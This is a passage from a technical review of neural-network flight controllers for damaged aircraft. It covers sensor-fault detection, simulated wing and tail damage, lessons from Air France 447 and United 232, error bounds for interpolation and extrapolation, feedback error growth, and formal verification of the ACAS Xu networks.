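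The 104 out of 105 result is decent evidence of detection, but it doesn't show that the aircraft would stay under control. The faults didn't exist until after the aircraft had finished flying, so no controller ever flew on a bad reading or its replacement. In real use, the predicted roll rate would influence the next aileron command, which is one of the inputs to the next prediction, so errors could circulate and grow.

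Some of these estimators keep learning in flight. *Neural-network-based scheme for sensor failure detection, identification, and accommodation* (Napolitano, Neppach and colleagues, 1995) used a main network and a separate network for each sensor, which together detected and identified the failure. The failed sensor's network then supplied the replacement signal. The scheme handled both sudden and gradual failures in simulation. Learning in flight lets the predictions follow a changing aircraft, but unlike an estimator with fixed weights, a network that is still learning from a sensor can learn the sensor's drift if the drift is slow enough.

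Tests on real flight data are also encouraging. Augsberger (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of Different Classes of On-line State Estimators for Aerodynamics Angles*, compared two kinds of neural network with two kinds of Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a model's predictions with measurements according to how uncertain each is. The task was to replace failed sensors for airspeed, angle of attack and sideslip. The data came from a simulator, a small uncrewed research jet and a Tecnam P92 light aircraft. The networks made smaller errors than the filters, with no missed faults and no false alarms. ("On-line" in the title refers to producing estimates in real time. Augsberger used separate flights for training and testing.)

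### Why sensor faults are different

A frozen controller can respond to a failure only through its inputs, and a sensor fault corrupts those inputs. The pitch example from the previous section shows what can go wrong. The computer estimated the fraction of elevator effectiveness that remained from

k = (pitch acceleration − M_q·q) / (M_δ·δ)

Suppose the pitch gyroscope fails and reads zero, and the computer derives pitch acceleration from that same gyroscope. Both terms in the numerator are then zero, so k is zero whatever the elevator's position, and a working elevator appears to have no effect. A policy trained on weak elevators but never on failed gyroscopes would tend to command more and more elevator on an aircraft that is already responding.

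A jammed control surface can also be mistaken for a sensor failure. Hussain's yaw network uses the rudder command, not the rudder's actual position. If the rudder jams, the aircraft no longer yaws as commanded, the residual grows, and the computer may replace a healthy gyroscope's reading with a prediction that assumes the rudder still works. Hussain's roll network has the yaw rate as an input, so a failed yaw gyroscope could set off the roll alarm as well. The sensor tests included no jammed surfaces, and the results list detection times only for the sensor with the fault.

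Limiting the inputs to the trained range doesn't solve this. The software around NASA's F-15 network would have accepted a false Mach reading of 0.5, and the network would have supplied the derivatives for the wrong speed.

Voting between duplicate sensors works well only when they fail independently. The airspeed sensors did not fail independently on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode called alternate law. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the system rejected the air data as designed,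 and that alternate law has fewer protections against leaving the safe range of flight.

The copilots lost control of the flight path. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first false readings, killing all 228 people on board. The accident shows that one cause can affect several duplicate sensors at once. It doesn't show that bad readings alone make an aircraft impossible to fly, because most of the causes the BEA lists concern the crew, including inappropriate control inputs and the failure to recognise the stall.

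Rejecting the airspeed data was sensible, because the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The effect of a control surface grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so a controller that set its commands for 60 knots would move the elevator about (275/60)² = 21 times too far, or to its limit.

The false readings were also brief. They lasted 29 seconds on the left display, 54 on the standby instrument and up to 61 on the right, according to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, a summary of the accident. Other A330s had already experienced the same problem in similar weather.

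A training simulator can easily miss a failure like this. If each of three speed sensors fails independently in 5% of simulated flights, all three fail together in only one flight in 8,000. To represent icing, engineers have to program a cause that affects all three and let the sensors recover. Hussain's scheme treats a sensor as failed for the rest of the flight, which suits a broken gyroscope but would leave the controller relying on predictions long after the ice had melted. A network that predicts airspeed works as a backup only if none of its inputs come from the iced probes.

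### From lost structure to changed numbers

Engineers represent damage by changing the aircraft model. In *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation*, Nguyen does this for NASA's generic transport model, a simulated twin-engine airliner, after it loses 28% of its left wing. The damage reduces the aircraft's mass by 1.2%, shifts its centre of gravity by about 4% of the wing's average front-to-back width, and reduces its moment of inertia in roll (its resistance to starting or stopping a roll) by 12%.

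The loss of symmetry matters much more than those modest changes. The right wing now produces more lift than the left, so the right aileron, the only roll control remaining in the model, has to stay at 27.3 degrees, out of a maximum of 35, to balance the difference.

Nguyen's equation for roll, with rounded numbers, is

roll acceleration = −1.36p − 0.27q + 0.52r − 11.0α − 8.9β + 3.2δ_a − 0.05δ_e + 1.4δ_r

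Here p, q and r are the roll, pitch and yaw rates, α is the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), β is sideslip, and the δ terms are the aileron, elevator and rudder angles. The angles are all changes from the new balanced position. On an intact aircraft, symmetry makes the q, α and δ_e terms zero, because pitching the nose up doesn't roll an aircraft with two equal wings.

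On the damaged aircraft, each extra degree of angle of attack produces 11 degrees per second squared of roll acceleration, which takes 11.0/3.2, or about 3.4 degrees, of aileron to cancel. Only 7.7 degrees of aileron are left, so it reaches its limit after the angle of attack increases by about 2.3 degrees. In Nguyen's simulation, a controller without adaptation was given gentle pitch commands of about three degrees each way. The aileron hit its limit, and the aircraft rocked between almost 40 degrees of bank on one side and 20 on the other. The best of the controllers that re-estimated the aircraft's parameters in flight kept the bank nearly steady, so a computer with good enough estimates could control the damaged aircraft.

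Standard simulations use equations of motion written around the centre of gravity, but damage can move that point instantly. In *General Equations of Motion for a Damaged Asymmetric Aircraft*, Bacon and Gregory (2007) derive equations that can keep using the old centre of gravity as a reference point after the real one has moved.

Simpler models only scale existing coefficients, as the pitch example did with the elevator's effectiveness. This is reasonable if the elevator has lost area or its actuator has weakened. But the coefficient linking angle of attack to roll is zero on a healthy aircraft, and scaling leaves it at zero. Randomly varying every coefficient by 20%, or even 90%, would never produce the −11.0 in Nguyen's equation. Training only on scaled models therefore gives a policy no examples of how pulling the nose up can use up the available aileron travel.

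A NASA simulator study that Nguyen describes suggests that the difference between types of simulated failure matters in practice. Eight test pilots flew several adaptive controllers with different failures and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower is better. When the researchers only scaled the effects of the controls, Nguyen's hybrid controller improved the average rating from 5 to 3. But it did worse than the benchmark, an older adaptive method, in one type of failure where motion about one axis disturbed another. Tests with only scaled failures would not have revealed this weakness. These controllers learned in flight, so the result doesn't transfer directly to frozen ones.

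### What wind-tunnel tests add

Aerodynamic data for a damaged aircraft can be calculated or measured. Nguyen used a vortex lattice method, which divides the wing into panels and calculates the flow around them. Shah's *Aerodynamic Effects and Modeling of Damage to Transport Aircraft* reports wind tunnel measurements. NASA researchers tested a 5.5% scale model of an airliner with 22 kinds of damage, including holes and the loss of tips, flaps, rudders or the whole vertical tail.

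Tail damage mostly reduced stability, roughly in proportion to the area lost. With the whole vertical tail gone, the aircraft no longer turned back into the airflow by itself, and little else on an airliner can provide that stability. Wing damage mostly left less control available, and the rolling effect of a lost wingtip grew with angle of attack, much as in Nguyen's model.

Shah also found that four degrees of sideslip with the damaged wing forward counteracted a good part of the unwanted roll and used only about 15% of the rudder's range. This works because a swept-wing airliner tends to roll when it flies slightly sideways. A policy could learn to do this in training, but only if the simulator models the link between sideslip and roll.

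The most important result is that an aircraft with moderate or large wing damage might be controllable at high speed but unable to slow down enough to land. Flying slowly requires a higher angle of attack, which makes the roll problem worse. Shah compared the angle an airliner needs at a normal speed for landing without flaps with the highest angle that leaves half the roll control free for manoeuvring. With moderate or large damage, the first could exceed the second. Such an aircraft would still count as a success in a training run that ends after forty seconds of steady cruise.

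A failure's label in the simulator can also be misleading. To study jammed control surfaces, Hussain chose an X-Plane option that made the Cessna's elevators appear stuck on screen. Elevators stuck near zero deflection should have had little effect in level flight, but the aircraft pitched down and crashed. Hussain learned from other developers that X-Plane was calculating the flight as if the elevators were missing. A policy trained with that option would have learned to handle missing elevators instead of jammed ones.

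Hussain then switched to wing loss and reported that a roll controller that adapted in flight kept an Airbus A320 simulated in X-Plane flying with 66% of one wing missing. This is hard to reconcile with NASA's results, in which Nguyen's airliner needed 78% of its aileron travel after losing 28% of a wing, and Shah treated a 55% loss as extreme. The aircraft differ, and an Israeli F-15 fighter once landed with almost a whole wing gone. But the damage may be easier to survive in X-Plane than in reality, and more X-Plane flights would not reveal that.

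### What damage models tend to omit

Real damage often comes in combinations. Shah tested each kind separately and never combined, say, a hole with a missing tip. Some such limit is unavoidable, but the separate results can't simply be added together if damage to one part disturbs the air flowing over another. For example, torn metal on the fin can make an intact rudder less effective.

Simple models also get subtler airflow effects wrong. Shah warns that a damaged wing may resist a roll to the left differently from a roll to the right. Nguyen's roll equation uses a single number for this resistance, −1.36, in both directions. More recent work fills some of these gaps. *Fault tolerant control for fixed wing aircraft with asymmetric damage* (2025) describes a model of wing damage based on wind-tunnel tests. *Flight Dynamics and Maneuver Loads on a Commercial Aircraft* adds non-linear terms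 and calculates the loads on the damaged wing during manoeuvres.

Those loads matter because damage can grow. A hard turn, for example, might tear more off a weakened wing. Most models remove a piece of the aircraft at one instant and simulate no further damage. If the simulated wing can't break further, training doesn't penalise a policy for manoeuvres that would break a real one.

Many models also treat the aircraft as rigid. Real wings and tails bend and vibrate, and Nguyen warns that a controller that reacts too strongly can excite vibrations the model leaves out. Shah's tests covered only aerodynamics, and Shah says an accurate prediction would also have to include the structure, engines and other systems.

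The largest omission may be the first seconds after the wing breaks. Nguyen's simulation starts with the aircraft already rebalanced and its aileron at 27.3 degrees, countering about 88 degrees per second squared of roll acceleration (27.3 × 3.2). When the wing breaks, however, the aileron would still be near its centre. Nguyen's roll equation predicts that, without correction, the aircraft would reach roughly 30 degrees of bank after one second and 85 after two. These figures are rough because the equation is only reliable for small changes and the intact aircraft would have been flying at a slightly lower angle of attack, but the controller clearly faces a much harder task than keeping a rebalanced aircraft steady.

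### Werbos's objection and a reply

These first seconds were central to the objection Werbos raised in 2001. He criticised small sets of well-specified damage cases, as well as simulations that implicitly assumed a missile strike would not change an aircraft's angle of attack by even one degree. In Nguyen's model, a one-degree change uses almost half of the remaining aileron travel.

Werbos argued that the controller has to find the best response while the aircraft is far from any planned flight condition, where linear models are badly wrong. He also thought engineers should maximize the probability of survival, because some damage is so severe that no controller can guarantee survival. White and Urnes's F-15 simulations, which used random damage, came closer to what he wanted.

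The controller can arguably balance the forces on the aircraft without identifying exactly what broke. A missing wingtip, a lost flap and a hole can all make an aircraft roll the same way, and the same aileron command can counter all three. Training on missing tips could therefore prepare a policy for some of the holes that nobody modelled. Feedback also corrects moderate errors in size, as in the pitch example, where a controller with the wrong stored entry still raised the nose.

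This reply works best when the simplified case differs from the real one only in degree. If a policy has learned to use more elevator when the aircraft responds weakly, that habit should help with many causes of weak response. It is much less convincing when the real damage creates a new link between motions, as wing loss does, because the familiar response can then make matters worse. Pulling up to stop a descent could cost the aircraft its remaining roll control. So a small set of cases can be useful if they cover the different kinds of response that the controller may need. Twenty cases of a weak elevator would not do that. (Researchers have tested one such gap directly, with the simulated loss of part of a Cessna Citation's tail.)

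Werbos himself favoured training in simulation, so his objection is strongest against claims that a controller is ready for damage in general because it succeeded on a few tidy cases.

### When the model leaves out the remedy

United Airlines Flight 232 shows another way a damage model can fail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), a fan disk in the tail engine broke apart on 19 July 1989. The pattern and energy of the debris exceeded the protection designed into the hydraulic systems. The DC-10 lost all three systems to this single cause, much as Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings. The crew also saw damage on both sides of the horizontal tail.

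A simple model can represent the loss of all control surfaces by multiplying the effect of each one by zero. But the only controls in Nguyen's equations are the aileron, elevator and rudder, and the engines just maintain the airspeed, so no policy could save the aircraft in that simulator. Designers who leave out unrecoverable failures, as Marquis and Farhood did with surfaces stuck far from centre, would then have a good reason to leave out this one.

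The real aircraft still had two working engines with separate throttles. It began to turn and descend to the right, and the captain reduced the left engine's thrust, which brought the wings back towards level. An off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger then worked the throttles, one in each hand, because the aircraft kept pulling to the right. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the aircraft as "minimally controllable". The crew kept it in the air for 44 minutes and reached the runway at Sioux City, but it was descending fast and the right wing dropped just before touchdown. A policy could learn any of this only if its designers gave it separate control of each engine and simulated how slowly thrust changes the flight path.

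## What does a neural network do between and beyond its training points?

Even an accurate simulator supplies only a finite number of examples. A policy might be trained on elevators with 100% and 30% of their normal effect and then have to fly an aircraft whose elevator has 50%. Its commands then come from weights that training adjusted for other cases, and they may not suit this one.

### Smooth but not necessarily correct

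The units in NASA's F-15 network used the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. With one input and one layer of such units, a network computes

g(x) = w₁·tanh(a₁x + b₁) + w₂·tanh(a₂x + b₂) + … + c

Each term is a smooth curve, so the sum is smooth too. Training pulls the curve close to the training points, and between them it takes some route without breaks. Calise and Rysdyk, in *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks*, count this as an advantage over lookup tables, because the network interpolates with no extra computation. They also warn that when engineers blend controllers designed for separate flight conditions, the result may lack the good properties each has at its own design point. A network can disappoint between its training points in the same way. (One drone trial has tested this with the rudder stuck between trained positions.)

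The earlier pitch example shows how far off a smooth interpolation can be between training points. If a fraction k of the elevator's effect remains, the correct elevator angle is 3/k degrees, which is 3 degrees for a healthy elevator and 10 degrees for one at 30%. If a network trains on only those two cases and interpolates linearly between them, it commands 8 degrees at k = 0.5, where the correct angle is 6. The aircraft then accelerates at 15 degrees per second squared instead of the intended 10, even though the network makes no error on its training points.

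### A bound on the error

Engineers can limit this kind of error if they know how fast the correct command and the network's output can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let f be the correct function, with constant L_f, and g the network, with constant L_g. Take a new input x whose nearest training point, x′, is a distance d away. Then

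f(x) − g(x) = [f(x) − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − g(x′)] + [g(x′) − g(x)]

If the network's error at its training points is at most ε, the three brackets are no larger than L_f·d, ε and L_g·d. Adding them gives

error at x ≤ ε + (L_f + L_g)·d

In the pitch example, 3/k changes fastest at k = 0.3, by about 33 degrees per unit of k. The straight line changes by 10 degrees per unit everywhere. The case k = 0.5 lies 0.2 from the nearest training point, so the error is at most (33.3 + 10) × 0.2, or 8.7 degrees. The actual error was 2 degrees. The bound is loose because it allows for the correct command and the network's output changing in opposite directions, each at its maximum rate, over the whole distance.

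*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) tightens the bound by replacing L_f + L_g with a single constant for the difference between the two functions. This constant is never larger than the sum. In the pitch example it is about 23, which lowers the bound to 4.7 degrees.

A designer can also use the formula to choose the number of training points. Suppose the command must be within 1 degree of correct and ε is 0.2. A network that follows the curve closely must also have a slope of about 33, so d can be at most 0.8/66.7 = 0.012. This requires 31 values of k between 0.3 and 1. If the network receives the logarithm of k and the training values are spaced by a constant ratio, 17 are enough, because the steepest slope drops from 33 to 10.

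Engineers can calculate an upper limit on L_g from the network's weights, but L_f is harder to bound in practice because it depends on how the aircraft behaves, including in conditions nobody has measured. Knuth and colleagues estimate their constant by recording the steepest slope in each of many batches of samples, fitting a distribution to those maxima, and taking a value towards the top of the likely range. The estimate would be too low if the samples missed a steep region. Their full method needs three such constants, so if each estimate has a 95% chance of being high enough, the overall guarantee has only about an 86% chance of holding.

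The bound also fails when two failures give the same readings but need opposite commands, because no value of L_f is then large enough.

### Where the bound stops helping

Close to a stall, the correct command can change abruptly. Raising the nose increases the wing's lift below the stalling angle but reduces it above that angle, where the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. If the correct elevator command goes from 5 degrees nose-up to 5 degrees nose-down within a tenth of a degree of angle of attack, L_f is 100. With training points one degree apart, d can be 0.5, and the bound allows an error of at least 50 degrees, which is more than most elevators can move. If the change is instantaneous, there is no finite bound. The output of a network with finite weights still changes continuously across the jump, so at some angle it commands zero elevator when the correct command is 5 degrees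 nose-up or nose-down.

Actuator limits cause milder trouble. If the elevator stops at 20 degrees, the required angle of 3/k reaches the stop at k = 0.15. If the elevator has less effect than that, the controller has to add something else, such as the ailerons or engines. The correct command to these is zero until k falls to 0.15, then rises as k falls further. A smooth network tends to round off this corner. But if the best response is a different manoeuvre, the correct command can jump.

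One way to handle jumps is to have a network score the possible actions instead of outputting an action directly. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, study networks that do this for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells uncrewed aircraft when to turn. An aircraft catching up with a slower one can pass on either side, but the average of left and right is straight ahead. The networks therefore score five options (strong left, weak left, no turn, weak right and strong right), and the software picks the best. In one simulated encounter, aircraft that started more than about 2,000 feet to the left turned left and the others turned right. The scores can vary smoothly even where the chosen turn changes abruptly. The networks still have to put the dividing line in the right place, and the original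 difficulty would return if the correct scores themselves jumped.

### The cost of closely spaced training points

Keeping d small is easy with one fault parameter but quickly becomes impossible with many. Five levels of each parameter make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations for 6 parameters and about 9.8 million for 10. Halving the gaps between levels takes nine levels instead of five, which raises the counts to about 531,000 and 3.5 billion.

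The distance to the nearest point grows too. Scale every parameter to run from 0 to 1, so that five levels are 0.25 apart. With one parameter, no failure is more than 0.125 from a training point. In the middle of a cell with 6 parameters the distance is 0.125 × √6, or 0.31, and with 10 it is 0.40. A full grid of 9.8 million cases can therefore give a weaker guarantee than five cases did for a single parameter. (These distances depend on the scaling. Someone has to decide how many degrees of jammed rudder count as being as far apart as a 10% loss of elevator.)

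The ACAS Xu networks replaced a table that had seven inputs and 120 million grid points, an average of only about 14 levels per input. Each point held five scores, for 600 million numbers in all.

Designers need far fewer training points if they know which parameters matter together. Marquis and Farhood's six fault numbers, with five stuck positions for each surface, need only 216 combinations instead of 15,625 because a position matters only when the surface is stuck. NASA's F-15 engineers similarly used aerodynamics to limit each derivative to at most five of the network's eight inputs. With ten values per input, five inputs make 100,000 records, while all eight would make 100 million. This reduction relies on the omitted inputs having little effect, which is easier to establish for an intact aircraft than for a damaged one.

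### NASA's checks between the points

For the F-15 network, Mackall and colleagues tell testers to look for gaps in the wind-tunnel data used for training, and for unexpected jumps in the network's output between data points. Testers can find the jumps by calculating how much the output changes for a small change in an input, and then how much that slope changes. Mackall and colleagues also recommend examining the whole boundary of the flight envelope, or a sufficient sample of it, instead of just the corners and midpoints, and taking particular care near the speed of sound, where the gains can change rapidly.

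The guide's sample data contain a reversal that the slope check would catch. At Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, one coefficient rises by about 0.0002 per degree of sideslip up to 5 degrees, then falls by about 0.0011 per degree from 5 to 10 degrees. A tester can't tell from the slopes alone whether the air really behaves this way or the value at 5 degrees is a mistake.

In the same data, the training values at 2, 7.5 and 12.5 degrees of sideslip lie, to within rounding, on straight lines between the values at 0, 5, 10 and 15. They were probably interpolated from a table with entries every 5 degrees. If so, the network's training points in this range are at most 3 degrees apart, but the table entries behind them are 5 degrees apart. The interpolated points make d look smaller without adding any information about the aerodynamics between those entries.

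In an appendix to the guide, Schumann applies the slope check to a made-up function with two nearly flat regions joined by a steep one, as might occur between subsonic and supersonic flight. A network with eight hidden units learned the function from 656 evenly spaced examples. Its slopes were low in the flat regions and high in the transition, which Schumann recommends analysing closely. In flat regions, one test point can represent a larger area, so testers need fewer points. But the check uses the network's own slopes, so a network that has smoothed over a real jump in the aircraft's behaviour could pass.

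Mackall and colleagues also warn that a low average error doesn't prove adequate training across the whole envelope. In an example from Schumann, training ended, apparently successfully, after only 100 iterations because the target outputs were so small that the error was already below the default threshold of 0.001. The bound's ε was small in absolute terms but too large relative to the outputs to be useful.

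### Inside or outside the training data

Interpolation is prediction inside the region the training data span, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. With one input, the region runs from the lowest training value to the highest. With two, it is the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the training points. This region is called the convex hull, and the idea extends to any number of inputs.

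Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 inputs, a new example almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training set. For points spread evenly through a ball in D dimensions, the number needed to enclose a new one grows like 2^(D/2)/D, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. Since image classifiers still do well on new pictures, they conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to accuracy. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation, though of limited extent, even with 64 features.

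This argument is much weaker when there are only a handful of fault parameters, as Balestriero and colleagues' own results show. They randomly selected a few of the features that networks or random projections compute from images. With 10 features, between 81% and 95% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 features, between 0% and 22% did. For six fault parameters, a grid that includes every combination of their extreme values encloses all failures within those ranges, so a failure outside the hull is more severe than any in training.

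If six parameters are drawn uniformly and independently for each training case, only about one case in a million has all six in the worst tenth of their ranges. A random training set can therefore leave combinations of severe faults outside its convex hull, even when each parameter value is within the range the set covers.

Fault parameters outside the hull of the training points are a useful warning, but being inside it is weaker reassurance, since the elevator at 50% was inside and still got the wrong command. The policy also has inputs besides the fault parameters. Marquis and Farhood's takes 40 numbers in total, and adding a history of the last ten readings would make it 400. In that larger space, an aircraft probably leaves the hull often, even with a fault from the middle of the trained range. Engineers therefore need to check separately whether the fault is within its trained range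 and whether the aircraft's motion resembles anything in the simulations.

### Beyond the data

What a network does far outside its data depends partly on its units. A tanh unit saturates as its input grows. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(3) is 0.995. Once every unit has saturated, the network's output stays constant however far the input goes. The other common type, the ReLU unit, outputs zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. A network of ReLU units is made of straight pieces, and the last piece extends indefinitely.

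Suppose the elevator angle needed for a manoeuvre is inversely proportional to the square of the airspeed, and the training data stop at speed V. At 1.5V the correct angle is 44% of its value at V. A tanh network that levelled off at V would still command the full angle it commanded at V, more than twice the correct one. A ReLU network that continued at the slope it had learned at V would command zero deflection at 1.5V, and at higher speeds it would deflect the elevator in the wrong direction.

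Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the outputs of ReLU networks become nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs leave the range of the training data. They trained networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs along paths outwards from the origin. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The researchers also proved that the output approaches a straight line for an idealised network with two layers, infinite width and very small training steps. The trained ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Tanh networks extrapolated well only when the function to be learned was itself a tanh and the training range was wide enough.

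Networks extrapolated even a linear function accurately only if the training data covered every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant, or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the training data grew much larger. A training set in which only the left wing breaks has the same defect.

Their work also suggests fixing this by building the known curve into the network's inputs or structure, so that the network only has to learn a straight line. They tested this with graph neural networks on tasks including shortest paths and the motion of bodies under gravity. In the pitch example, the correct angle 3/k is curved in k but straight in 1/k, so a network that received 1/k would have a much better chance below the trained range. Dynamic inversion has the same advantage because its control law already contains the division by k.

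Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found instead that networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was often close to the best single answer one could give without seeing the input. They trained networks on eight image and text datasets and tested them on inputs such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's fixed offsets. There were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

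Xu and colleagues found that networks continue in a straight line, and Kang and colleagues found that they drift towards a constant, but the experiments changed the inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger and larger in one direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern of high-dimensional inputs, and their theoretical analysis limits the inputs' size. Xu and colleagues' results are the better guide for a fault parameter that goes beyond its trained range. Kang and colleagues' results may matter more for a drone that flies by camera.

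Kang and colleagues used the drift toward a constant by designing the training so that the constant was a cautious answer. Their classifiers scored +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which made abstaining the default. A flight controller can't abstain, and if it trains to minimise squared error on equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand failures, its default may be to leave the ailerons centred, which is a bad response when part of a wing is missing.

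More recent theory is somewhat more hopeful. Like the Lipschitz bound, many guarantees for unfamiliar data limit the error to the error on training-like data plus a penalty for how much conditions have changed. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, point out that more training data doesn't reduce this penalty, so the guarantees are of little use for large changes. They prove a stronger guarantee for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series reproduces them around every point. For these functions, the error outside the training range can shrink towards zero as the data grow, out to a distance that depends on how smooth the function is.

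The function 3/k is this smooth for every k above zero, so in principle, data from elevators between 30% and 100% determine the right command for every smaller k above zero. In practice, the data contain noise, and extrapolating can magnify it. If engineers fit a polynomial of degree n and use it at k = 0.15, the upper limit on how much it can magnify small errors grows like 2.45ⁿ, which is nearly 8,000 when n is 10. Using lower-degree polynomials reduces this magnification, but accuracy then improves much more slowly as data accumulate.

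Adcock and colleagues find that the penalty with many inputs is milder if the function depends more and more smoothly on the later ones. In one experiment, an ordinary network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft's wing. Its error on inputs beyond the training range kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than its error within the range. Their proofs use specially constructed networks and assume that the function is holomorphic. A function with a jump isn't, so the stall is as hard to learn as before.

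### How feedback compounds errors

The errors discussed so far each affect a single command, but in flight, each command also affects the next set of inputs. A slightly wrong command moves the aircraft into a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next command may be worse.

Let e be how far the aircraft has strayed from the path that correct commands would have produced. In one step, the control loop multiplies the existing deviation by some factor L, and the network's error adds up to η more:

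next e ≤ L·e + η

If L is 0.9 and η is 0.1 degrees, the deviation never exceeds η/(1 − L), which is 1 degree. If L is 1.1, the limit on the deviation passes 9 degrees after 25 steps, or one second at the rate of Marquis and Farhood's policy.

But η is unlikely to stay constant, because the Lipschitz bound lets the network's error grow with distance from the training data. If η is 0.1 + c·e, the multiplying factor becomes L + c. In the stable loop with L = 0.9, a c of 0.05 doubles the limit to 2 degrees. A c of 0.15 raises the factor to 1.05, and the bound on the error no longer levels off. The bound reaches about 21 degrees after two seconds and keeps growing. A network that is accurate enough on familiar states can thus destabilise a loop that would be stable with a constant error. These figures are upper bounds, and real errors may partly cancel.

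In the ACAS Xu tests, small differences in calculation sometimes led to large differences in position. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran the same encounters in two software tools that calculated the aircraft's motion slightly differently, with 1,000 random starting points for each encounter. In most encounters, the final positions agreed to within a tiny fraction of a foot. When a faster aircraft approached from directly behind, the sideways positions differed by 243 feet on average and by about 1,100 feet at most. The two simulations had produced different turns at one step, and the paths separated from there.

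Reinforcement learning offers some protection because the policy flies the simulator itself during training, so it visits the states that its own mistakes lead to and learns to recover from them. A network that only copies correct commands from recorded flights may never see those states. The protection covers only the failures in the simulator, because under a new failure the same mistakes lead to different states, which the policy may not have learned to recover from.

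Another defence is to avoid unfamiliar states. Knuth and colleagues define a region around the training points where the bound on the model's error is small enough to trust. Their planner aims only for points far enough inside this region that the worst error within the bound can't carry the vehicle out. They tested it on learned models of a four-propeller drone and a robot arm, where a planner that ignored the error bound could become unsafe. Their guarantee requires at least as many controls as quantities describing the vehicle's state. A conventional aircraft has about a dozen such quantities but only four main controls. After serious damage, it may also be unable to stay near its training data.

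### Formal verification

Testing a network at any number of points leaves gaps between them. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a region.

A verification tool passes the whole input region through the network at once. The simplest method tracks the range of each unit, which can greatly overestimate the range of possible outputs. Suppose two hidden units both output x, and the final output is the difference between them. The true output is always zero, but if x can be anything from 0 to 1, a tool that tracks only ranges has to allow for outputs between −1 and 1. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used star sets, which describe a region by its centre, a set of directions and limits on how far it extends along them. Star sets preserve the relationship between the two units. If the calculated output region still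 overlaps the unsafe outputs, the tool can split the input region into smaller ones and try again.

Many earlier studies of ACAS Xu checked the networks' outputs at a single instant. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues checked whole encounters, in which each turn affects the next decision. They allowed the aircraft's starting position to vary by 5,000 feet either way in one direction and 200 in the other, and counted it as unsafe within 500 feet of the intruder. They used two tools, and both found the aircraft safe in all ten encounters, one taking about three minutes per encounter on average and the other about 39 hours. Random simulations could not have given the same assurance, because a dangerous starting point might fall between the samples.

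The result covers only 5 of the system's 45 networks and ten of the many possible encounters. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at constant speeds, and the intruder flies straight. The model treats an aircraft as a point that can immediately start turning at the commanded rate. The networks receive exact positions, although the real system has to estimate them from sensors. The faster tool replaces the curved equations of motion with local straight-line approximations, so its proof depends on how accurate those are.

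Choosing the region to verify is a separate problem. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu objects to the common practice of verifying every combination of input values between each input's minimum and maximum. This treats inputs as independent when they are often strongly linked. The ranges for NASA's F-15 network, for example, include Mach 0.2 at 50,000 feet, where the air is too thin for the aircraft to fly so slowly. Liu argues that a counterexample outside real operating conditions is irrelevant to certification, and proposes verifying over a convex hull instead.

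That makes sense for a healthy aircraft, but a failure can break the usual links between inputs. On Air France Flight 447, the left-hand display showed about 60 knots at cruising altitude. A hull built from normal flights would exclude that combination, so a tester might dismiss the controller's response to it as irrelevant. For a fault-tolerant controller, the region has to include the strange readings that failed sensors produce.

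Verification can completely settle the network's side of the error bound, because engineers have every weight and can calculate exactly what the network will do. But the proof has to rely on a model of the aircraft to determine the correct command after damage. In the pitch example, engineers might prove that a policy keeps the aircraft under control for every k between 0.3 and 1, including values between those used in training. The proof would not cover wing damage that links pitch to roll, because the model doesn't include roll.

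## How do off-line trained controllers cope with failures they were not trained on?

No list of failures is complete, so researchers leave some out of training and then test the controller on them. The omitted failure may lie between two trained ones, be more severe than any of them, or cause behavior that appeared in no training flight. Some researchers train on no failures at all. Almost all of these tests were in simulation. The controllers coped with many failures that were not in their training, and training on more failures sometimes made them perform worse.

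### Between trained values

The mildest test uses a type of fault the controller was trained on, but at a new setting. Marquis and Farhood trained the controller for their small fixed-wing aircraft with control surfaces stuck at 0, 25% or 50% of full travel in either direction. For the tests, they added positions of 12.5% and 37.5% and ran 1,000 simulated flights in which one aileron or the rudder stuck at a random moment.

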